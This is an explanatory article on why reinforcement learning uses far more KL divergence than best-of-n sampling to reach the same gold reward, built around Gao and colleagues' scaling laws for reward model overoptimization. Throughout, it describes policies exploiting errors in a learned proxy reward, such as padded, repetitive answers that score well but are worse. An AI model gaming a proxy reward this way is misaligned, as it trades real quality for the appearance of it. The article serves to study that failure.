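# Why reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same true reward

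## What do gold reward, best-of-n, reinforcement learning and KL divergence mean here?

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning are two ways to get better responses from a language model. Both start from the same model and rely on an automatic score that predicts how much people would like a response. Best-of-n draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself until high-scoring responses become common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the two in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They found that reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, before it reaches the same true quality.

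### The model and its two rewards

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It produces a response by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and appending it. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. For each prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses y, written π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a *policy*. The *reference policy* is the language model before optimization. For Gao and colleagues, it was a GPT-3 model already trained to imitate responses written by people.

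It is hard to write down what makes a response good, and much easier to say which of two is better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built on this for summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers saw a post with two summaries and picked the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, took in a post and a summary and returned a single number r. Training adjusted this network to make the following loss small, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)):

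$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The difference between two rewards is then the predicted log-odds that a labeller prefers the first summary. Equal rewards mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Only differences affect this prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues shift every reward model so that the reference policy's average reward is zero.

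The score from this learned model is the *proxy reward*. It differs from human judgement because the network has limited capacity and was trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. For example, Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a forum for sharing embarrassing stories rather than asking for advice. Their smaller reward model preferred the version with the question about two times in three.

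Any method that searches for high proxy reward will find errors of this kind along with real improvements. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized lightly, labellers liked the summaries more, but with much heavier optimization the reward model's predictions became anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. Nathan Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized model really does improve on the measure used to train it, but that measure doesn't correctly capture true quality.

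Finding where that stage begins takes many judgements of true quality, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, and defined true quality as that model's score. This score is the *gold reward*. The model also labelled pairs of responses, and smaller reward models trained on those labels supplied the proxy reward. Every response in the experiment thus has two scores, and the optimization uses only the proxy. The experiment does not test whether the gold reward matches what people want.

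### Best-of-n sampling

The procedure takes a prompt and a number n.

1. Draw n responses to the prompt, independently, from the reference policy.
2. Score each of them with the proxy reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score and throw the others away.

Best-of-n doesn't change the language model's weights, but it does define a new policy, because each response has a definite probability of being selected. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) considers a model with only two responses, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the bad response only if all n draws are bad, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. With n = 4, it returns the good response with probability 15/16. We can compare this policy with a trained model because both are distributions over responses and both started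 from the same distribution.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every reward, or squashing the scale at the top, leaves the winner unchanged.

Best-of-n sampling takes extra compute each time the model is used, because it generates and scores n candidates for every answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The compute is manageable at small n, and Lambert notes in *Rejection Sampling* that "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

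### Policy-gradient training

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights during training so that a single sample is likely to be good. The methods discussed here are *policy-gradient* methods, and one round of training goes roughly as follows.

1. Draw a batch of responses from the current policy.
2. Score each with the proxy reward model.
3. Compute an *advantage* for each: how far its reward lies above or below what one would expect. In PPO, the algorithm described below, a further network called the value function estimates the expectation.
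4. Adjust the weights to raise the probability of what had a positive advantage and lower the probability of what had a negative one.
5. Go back to the first step with the changed policy.

In symbols, step 4 follows the estimate

$$\hat g = \text{average over the batch of } \hat A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where θ stands for the weights and Â for the advantage. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes response y more likely, and the advantage sets how far to go that way, or whether to go the opposite way. Because the batch is finite, ĝ is a noisy estimate of the direction that would raise expected reward fastest. REINFORCE is the plainest algorithm of this type.

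Gao and colleagues used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. They wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch before drawing a new one. With the plain objective this often led to destructively large updates. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new weights and its probability under the policy that drew the batch. For a language model, an action is a token. The algorithm maximizes the average of

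$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A\big)$$

with ε typically 0.2. Take a token with probability 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, and raising it further earns nothing more. With a negative advantage the credit stops at 0.08. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as a cheap approximation to a trust region, meaning a zone around the current policy that one update should not leave.

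The clip restrains the policy's change in each round but doesn't cap the total change. If a token's probability starts at 1% and grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, it reaches 38% after twenty rounds, even though every round stays within the permitted interval. Gao and colleagues point out that the clip still makes the policy move away from its starting point much more slowly than it otherwise would.

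A separate and optional device ties the policy to its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a *KL penalty* from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. At β = 0.05, the value for their final policies, a response that training has made twenty times as likely loses 0.15 points of reward. They used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep responses close to those the reward model saw during its own training. The InstructGPT models used such a penalty too. Gao and colleagues set β to zero in all their experiments except those that studied the penalty itself, so in their main comparison only PPO's clipping slows the policy's change. That choice looks less unusual now than it did in 2022. According to Lambert's 2026 lecture *Regularization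 in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the training recipes of recent models such as GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no KL penalty.

### KL divergence as a budget

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one distribution lies from another. For a single prompt it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

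and the figures in the literature average this over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Optimization raises A to 0.9 and lowers B to 0.1. The KL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or 0.37 nats. A policy that always answered A would have a KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the reference policy had given A a probability of 0.01 instead, the KL of always answering A would be ln 100, or 4.61 nats, because KL is larger when the chosen response was rarer under the reference policy.

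KL depends on the order of the two policies, so it is not a true distance, although papers often call it one. Swapping the policies in the 0.9 and 0.1 example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. Work on this question puts the optimized policy first and the reference policy second, so the average is over responses from the optimized policy. With this order, dropping responses adds little KL. A policy that discards half of the reference policy's probability and keeps the rest in proportion has a KL of only 0.69 nats. Producing responses that the reference policy almost never gave adds a lot of KL, and producing one that it could never give makes the KL infinite.

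Gao and colleagues describe KL as "a resource to be spent", and there are practical reasons to keep it small. The reward model was trained on responses much like those of the reference policy, so its scores should be trusted less as the policy moves away from the reference. A small KL also suggests that the model has kept most of its earlier abilities, as Beirami and colleagues argue. Lambert reports some evidence for this from Shenfeld and colleagues, who used KL alone to predict how much a model had forgotten, with an R² of 0.96, though their KL takes the reference policy as its first argument. Researchers therefore plot reward against KL and prefer the method whose curve is higher. *KL efficiency* is how much reward a method gains for a given KL.

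### Calculating the KL of best-of-n and estimating the KL of training

For best-of-n there is a formula:

$$\text{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post on the mathematics of best-of-n, gives the intuition. Keeping the best of n draws is a bit like sampling from the top 1/n of the reference policy's responses, and restricting a distribution to a part with probability 1/n costs exactly log n. The correction comes from the fact that the winner sometimes falls below the top 1/n. To get it, give every response a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy reward, so that draws from the reference policy spread evenly over that range. The winner lies below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density nuⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at rank u. The KL is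 the average of its logarithm, log n + (n−1) log u, over winners. The average of log u for a winner is −1/n, and the formula follows. (It assumes that no two draws tie or coincide; where they can, it gives only an upper bound.)

| n | log n | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.0 |

The formula doesn't depend on the reward model. Best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.91 nats whether the proxy is excellent or worthless, and the proxy's quality affects only the gold reward reached at that KL. The KL also grows very slowly with n. Beyond the first few rows, each further 2.3 nats takes ten times as many samples, which in practice limits best-of-n to small KLs.

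The KL of a trained policy has no such formula. It depends on everything that happened to the weights, and there are far too many possible responses to sum over. Researchers instead estimate it by drawing responses from the trained policy, subtracting each response's log-probability under the reference policy from its log-probability under the trained policy, and averaging the differences. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explains that this estimate is right on average but noisy, since many single terms are negative while the KL itself never is. In his test on two nearby bell curves with a true KL of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of a single term was 20 times the true value. Adding r − 1 to each term, where r is the reference probability divided by the trained one, reduced this to 1.4 times without introducing any bias. At a true KL of 0.5 nats the correction mattered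 far less, reducing the standard deviation from 2 times the true value to 1.7 times. A plot of reward against KL therefore uses calculated KL values for best-of-n and estimates from samples for trained policies.

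## How much more KL does reinforcement learning spend, and how was this measured?

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL for best-of-n and PPO, using the same reference policy and proxy reward models for both. PPO needed far more KL both to raise the gold reward by a given amount and to reach overoptimization. In a 2026 experiment that also scored both methods with a separate gold reward, reinforcement learning ended at much larger KLs than best-of-n. However, no experiment since Gao and colleagues' has precisely measured the ratio of the two methods' KLs at equal gold reward.

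### The experiment

The reference policy had 1.2 billion parameters and answered the kind of written instructions used for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues compared 100,000 pairs of its responses, always labelling the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They held back 10,000 comparisons for validation and trained the proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6 billion. The researchers dropped two even smaller proxies that did little better than guessing.

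They then optimized against these proxies with both methods. PPO ran without a KL penalty. Best-of-n went up to n = 1,000 at first and later to n = 60,000, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

Drawing fresh responses for every value of n would waste most of the work, so they drew one large pool per prompt and calculated what best-of-n would return on average from that pool. Sort the N responses in the pool from lowest to highest proxy reward. The response in place i wins if the other n − 1 draws all come from the i − 1 responses below it, which has probability

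$$P_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

With a pool of four responses and n = 2, there are six pairs. The top response wins three of them, the second wins two, the third wins one, and the last wins none. Dividing these counts by six gives each response's probability of being chosen, and weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the average gold reward for that n. The gold scores were scaled to a variance of 1, so gold rewards are in standard deviations.

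One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one scored highest by a weak, 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Of 100, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, and the gold reward rose back to 0.55. Gold rewards for single prompts often jump around like this, and the curves are smooth only after averaging over many prompts.

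### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues write their results in terms of d, the square root of KL. They do so because KL behaves like a squared distance. Shifting a bell curve by s standard deviations, for example, costs s²/2 nats, so doubling the shift quadruples the KL but only doubles d. After trying various formulas, they settled on one for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

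$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here R is the gold reward, which is zero at the reference policy, and α and β are fitted values that depend on the proxy.

For best-of-n, α is the initial slope, the gold reward gained per unit of d before overoptimization has any effect, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as d grows. In the RL law, α is instead the fitted gold reward at d = 1, a KL of 1 nat, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. From there, the gold reward per unit of d falls by β every time d grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The two α values therefore aren't comparable, and a higher α for RL wouldn't mean that its gold reward rises faster at the start.

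Setting the slopes to zero gives the peaks:

| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | about 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The last row follows from the shapes of the two laws, whatever their coefficients. If both laws held that far out, RL would lose its gains more gradually than best-of-n, even after accounting for RL's later peak.

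A larger proxy gives a smaller β in both laws, so the gold reward rises to a higher KL before it starts to fall. For best-of-n, both coefficients change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For RL, a single α fits every proxy size and only β changes. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

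Gao and colleagues also suggest what the coefficients mean. Suppose that the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and that both follow bell curves. Choosing responses for their proxy reward then partly means choosing them for their noise. The gold reward rises by only a fraction of the proxy's rise:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{gold})}{\text{Var}(\text{gold}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

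If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. Noise of this kind slows the rise in gold reward but can never make it fall. The paper therefore links this noise to α, and attributes β mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, where the proxy's score is no longer related to quality. This reading is plausible, but the paper's experiments don't separate the two effects.

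The RL law can't be right near the reference policy, because −log d grows without limit as d approaches zero, which makes the initial slope infinite. The law also puts RL above best-of-n at a small enough KL, whatever the coefficients, so it can't show which method is better there. Gao and colleagues knew this and tried alternatives. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gives a finite slope, but that version extrapolated substantially worse to high KL. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), also has a finite slope but needs a third fitted coefficient. Its best fits had a small γ, which makes it closely resemble the logarithmic law.

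The best-of-n formula has been tested more rigorously than the RL formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats of KL, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For RL, they fitted the formula to the low-KL part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen data from the whole range when they chose the formula.

### Slower to improve and slower to overoptimize

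On these curves, RL needs more KL than best-of-n to reach a given gold reward on the way up, and more KL to reach the peak, after which the gold reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n, while each RL step changes the policy that the previous step produced, so the KL keeps building up. In separate runs, they found that adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given KL. They also warn against using KL to compare how much optimization different methods have done.

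The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. RL starts with a larger gap between the two rewards, so it needs a bigger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward. It later overtakes best-of-n and reaches a higher peak gold reward.

The KL a method needs per unit of gold reward depends on how much KL it needs to raise the proxy reward and on how much of that rise carries over to gold reward. The curves for PPO and best-of-n in the second plot are fairly close, so PPO doesn't exploit the proxy's errors much more than best-of-n does. Most of PPO's extra KL must therefore go into raising the proxy reward itself. The larger gap between the curves at the start adds somewhat to the KL that PPO needs early on.

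PPO's higher peak also limits the range over which a single KL ratio applies. Some of the gold rewards PPO reached are above the best-of-n peak, and drawing more samples past that peak only lowers the gold reward. Best-of-n therefore has no KL to compare with PPO's at those rewards.

### A rough ratio from human judgements

Gao and colleagues present their curves and coefficients only as graphs, and the graphs for the two methods have different KL axes. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an earlier OpenAI paper, reports enough numbers to work out a rough ratio between the KL used by the two methods. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained GPT-3 models to search the web and answer questions with citations. They started from a reference policy that imitated human demonstrations, improved it with best-of-n and with PPO against the same reward model, then asked people which answers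 they preferred.

With the 175-billion-parameter model, people preferred best-of-64 to the reference policy 68% of the time and preferred PPO to the reference policy 58% of the time. The formula gives best-of-64 a KL of ln 64 − 63/64, or 3.2 nats. Nakano and colleagues stopped PPO at about 12 nats, counted over a whole episode of browsing and answering. PPO therefore used nearly four times as much KL for a smaller improvement.

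At equal quality the ratio would be larger. A preference of 68% corresponds to log-odds of 0.75, and 58% to log-odds of 0.32. If the log-odds from best-of-n grow in proportion to the square root of KL, best-of-n would reach 0.32 at about 0.6 nats, with three or four samples. PPO's 12 nats would be about twenty times as much. If the best-of-n curve bends downwards, as in the fitted law, best-of-n would have reached 0.32 at a lower KL and the ratio would be higher. But the estimate depends on an assumed curve and on one stopping point for PPO, so it gives an order of magnitude at best.

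Best-of-n also had advantages in WebGPT that have little to do with KL. The web is unpredictable, and best-of-n could try many searches and choose among them after seeing the results. The reward model's training data came mostly from the reference policy and from best-of-n, which may have made the reward model harder for best-of-n to exploit. PPO also needed careful tuning. Nakano and colleagues found that tuning the imitation model alone closed much of the initial gap between it and PPO. Still, this is the only comparison here in which people, rather than a gold model, judged both methods and the KL of both is known. Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that their experiments gave visually similar results in the WebGPT setting, but they don't show those curves.

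### A repetition with open models

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold reward. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, which corresponds to a KL of 8.4 nats. Most PPO runs stayed below a reported KL of 150, where the plots stop.

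The gold reward rose and then fell under PPO, as Gao and colleagues had also found. With best-of-n, overoptimization was hard to see within 8.4 nats of KL unless the proxy was trained on noisy labels.

The maximum KL figures of 150 for PPO and 8.4 for best-of-n are not in the same unit, as Coste and colleagues warn, so dividing them doesn't show that PPO's range was about 18 times as wide. For PPO, they averaged half the square of the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities instead of the log-ratio itself. This average is close to the KL only when the policies nearly agree. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so if they applied their formula to whole responses, a reading of 150 means a true KL of at most √300, or about 17 nats, which is only about twice the best-of-n maximum. If they applied it token by token and added up the results, this limit doesn't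 hold and the true KL could be much higher. Their plots support the rise and fall of gold reward under each method, but can't be used to calculate the ratio of KL between the two.

The sample answers give some idea of how the two methods changed the text differently. For a question about the nearest airport to Seattle, best-of-12,500 with a single reward model returned one sentence that named the right airport but also mentioned an irrelevant flight from San Francisco. The PPO policy also named the right airport, but then wrote a long paragraph repeating in slightly different words that the airport was a major hub.

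### A comparison from 2026

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) made the most recent comparison in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They used policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families, and defined gold reward as the average score of two larger reward models. They replaced PPO with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. They plotted proxy and gold reward against the square root of KL for RLOO and best-of-n.

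Best-of-n stopped at n = 256, which has a KL of at most 4.5 nats. After 600 steps of training, the Qwen policies had reached 112 or 119 nats and the Llama policies 179 or 261, depending on the proxy. They moved this far despite a small KL penalty (β = 0.005), which by the end was subtracting between 0.6 and 1.3 standard deviations of proxy reward from the average response. Large KLs therefore also occur with algorithms other than PPO and in training with a penalty. In a pilot run, the KL passed 4 nats before the first scheduled evaluation, so the team switched to evaluating every ten steps.

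The gold reward curves differed from those of 2022. Under RLOO, the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty with limiting the fall. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold reward fell by 0.067, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties. Under best-of-n, it did not fall up to n = 256.

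They also compared the methods at an equal KL of 4 nats. For each one, they calculated the share of the gain in proxy reward that had no matching gain in gold reward. A share of 0 means the whole gain was real, 1 means none of it was, and a negative share means gold reward rose by more than proxy reward.

| Policy | Proxy | Best-of-n at 4 nats | RL at 4 nats | RL after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
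| Qwen | Qwen | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

In three of the four pairings, a larger share of RL's gain than of best-of-n's was real at 4 nats. Gao and colleagues saw a larger early gap under RL, but they compared the methods at equal proxy reward, whereas Wang and colleagues compared them at equal KL. If RL is less KL-efficient, it has gained less proxy reward by 4 nats and has had less opportunity to exploit the proxy, which could explain the difference. Consistent with this explanation, all three runs with the Llama policy and the Llama proxy had gained less than 0.25 standard deviations of proxy reward at step 10, one of the two evaluations on either side of 4 nats.

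However, a share doesn't show the size of a gain. Two methods could have the same share at 4 nats even if one had gained 0.2 and the other 2. The table therefore shows how much of each method's gain in proxy reward is matched by gold reward, but not how much gold reward each method gets per nat.

### How few the gold-reward tests are

So three experiments plot both methods against KL with a separate gold score, but only the first was designed to compare their KL efficiency. Other studies include only part of this setup. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and used each in turn as the gold model for the others. They ran best-of-n and PPO without a KL penalty, but didn't match the two on KL, which they describe as difficult to control. The proxy's accuracy on a fixed test set correlated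 more strongly with the policy's gold performance for best-of-n (0.75) than for PPO (0.64). They attribute this to best-of-n being the more local and stable method.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192, a KL of about 8 nats. Their second method imitated the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty by reweighting responses already drawn from the reference policy according to the exponential of their proxy reward. The same formula described well how the best gold reward grew with the amount of preference data under both methods. But they did not train any policy, so they did not measure how much KL real training uses, and they leave that test to future work.

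Many papers on better reward models plot gold reward against KL for only one method. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) plots it for best-of-n from 0 to 5 nats. *APLOT* (2025) also plots it for best-of-n and tests PPO separately. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model and reproduces the rise and fall of gold reward under PPO, but does not include a best-of-n curve for comparison.

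Researchers repeat this finding more often than they test it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) state in *Helping or Herding?* that best-of-n tends to beat reinforcement learning at low KL, citing Gao and colleagues. Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that the KL of methods such as PPO is "much higher" than that of best-of-n. The results of Gao and colleagues, Nakano and colleagues and Wang and colleagues all support this. The 2022 curves from Gao and colleagues are still the best evidence of how much higher the KL is at the same gold reward.

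Comparisons based on proxy reward, or on win rates decided by the reward model being optimized, need no gold model and cost less to run. They can show how much KL each method needs to raise the proxy reward, which seems to account for most of the gap. They can't show when gold reward starts to fall, or the higher peak that Gao and colleagues found for RL. Win rates from human judges, as in WebGPT, avoid this problem, but they are expensive, and WebGPT compares best-of-n with only one trained policy of that size.

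## Does best-of-n aim at a better target than reinforcement learning?

Best-of-n does not aim at a better target than reinforcement learning if the goal is high expected reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an optimal policy with a known formula, and that policy gets slightly more expected reward per nat of KL than best-of-n does. If rewards follow a bell curve, it would need 10 to 20% less KL than best-of-n for the same reward. Real training needs far more KL than best-of-n, about twenty times as much in the rough estimate from WebGPT. The extra KL must therefore come from the way training changes the model, from limits on what the model can represent, or from training without a KL penalty.

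### The exponential tilt

For a single prompt, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

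This policy is the *exponential tilt* of the reference policy. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If one response has a reward β higher than another, the tilt multiplies the odds in its favor by e, about 2.7. If responses A and B are again equally likely, with rewards of 1 and 0, the tilt with β = 0.46 gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1.

To check that no other policy does better, solve the definition of the tilt for the reward. This gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting it into J makes the terms with π_ref cancel:

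$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z doesn't depend on π, and KL is zero when two policies are identical and positive otherwise. So J is highest exactly when π is the tilt.

The tilt also has the highest expected reward of any policy at its KL, because a policy with the same KL and a higher expected reward would have a higher J, and the tilt maximises J. Lowering β from a large value towards zero moves the tilt along the whole reward–KL frontier, from the reference policy towards the response with the highest reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves the same result for a fixed limit on KL instead of a penalty. Using the same β for every prompt gives the highest average reward at a given average KL, so the ideal policy has a higher KL on some prompts than on others.

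The equation for J also gives an exact account of excess KL. Let π be any policy, and let π\* be the tilt with the same expected reward. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

No policy can earn this reward at a lower KL than the tilt, and if a policy earns the same reward at a higher KL, the excess equals its divergence from the tilt. A trained policy that has a KL of 12 nats, for a reward available at 1 nat, is therefore 11 nats from the tilt. Policies near the frontier have to resemble the tilt. Yang and colleagues show that if a policy stays within the KL limit and its expected reward is within ε of the best possible under that limit, it is at most ε/β nats from the tilt.

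### How much reward a given KL can buy

Since J can't exceed β log Z, a policy with a KL of K has an expected reward of at most βK + β log Z. Aouad and colleagues use this inequality to bound the reward gain when rewards follow a bell curve. Let the rewards of the reference policy's responses have mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a bell curve, log Z equals μ/β + σ²/(2β²), so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu \;\le\; \beta K + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

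This holds for every positive β, and the right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K). With that value the bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

The tilt reaches this limit exactly. Tilting a bell curve shifts it upwards by σ²/β without changing its width, which produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats. Plotting reward against d, the square root of KL, therefore gives a straight-line frontier with a slope of 1.41σ.

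The expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution is a standard quantity in statistics, so we can compare best-of-n with this frontier.

| n | Reward gain of best-of-n | KL of best-of-n | KL of the tilt with the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.62 | 3.14 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 5.91 | 5.25 |

Best-of-n uses between 12 and 21% more KL than it needs, and the percentage shrinks as n grows. Errors in the KL formula for best-of-n can't hide a larger difference. The formula overstates the KL when the same response can come up twice, but Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. With n = 100 and no response more likely than one in a million, the error is at most 0.02 nats. Correcting it would lower the KL of best-of-n and so widen the gap to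 trained policies.

Aouad and colleagues derive a second limit on the gold reward, from the amount of preference data. In their model every possible response has its own independent gold reward, drawn from a bell curve, and a fraction p of all responses fits any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM fit the prompt. The policy knows nothing about the others, so it can do no better on average than pick the best of those 2pM. The gain in gold reward is then at most

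$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proxies in the 2022 experiment trained on 90,000 comparisons. Even with p = 1, the second term in this formula is only 12.1 nats, and in this model any KL beyond that would add no gold reward. The real limit isn't 12 nats, because the model assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas a real reward model generalizes to responses it has never seen. The limit also applies equally to every method, so it can't explain why PPO and best-of-n differ below it.

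The square-root bound depends much more on the bell curve. Suppose the share of responses with a reward above x is 1/x³ for x above 1, which gives rewards a standard deviation of 0.87. A policy could behave like the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise draw from the top trillionth of responses, whose average reward is 15,000. Its expected reward would rise by about 150 at a KL of only 0.22 nats, whereas the formula σ√(2K) gives a maximum rise of 0.57. Best-of-2 gains just 0.3 at 0.19 nats. Drawing less often from further into the tail can make the gain arbitrarily large and the KL arbitrarily small. Z is infinite for such rewards, so no exponential tilt exists.

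Real reward models give finite scores, but a handful of extreme ones could have a similar effect over a limited range of KL. If those scores are errors, an ideal reinforcement learner would exploit them more than best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. The learner's target, though better for proxy reward, could then be worse for gold reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that how well best-of-n works depends critically on the quality of the proxy. However, the 2022 results give little sign that such exploitation explains the gap, since PPO and best-of-n reached fairly similar gold rewards at equal proxy reward.

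### Why best-of-n comes close to the frontier

Yang and colleagues try to explain why best-of-n competes with methods designed to maximize reward at a given KL divergence. They model a response as m tokens drawn independently from one distribution, and its reward as the sum of the tokens' individual scores. With a KL limit of δ nats per token, they compare the tilt with best-of-n at n = e^(mδ). As responses get longer, their expected rewards become equal.

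Among long responses with the same high total reward, almost all the probability lies on those with one particular mix of tokens. Selecting by rank, as best-of-n does, and reweighting by exponentiated reward therefore both lead to that mix. In an example with three possible tokens and responses ten tokens long, best-of-3 already produced nearly the same average mix as the reweighting.

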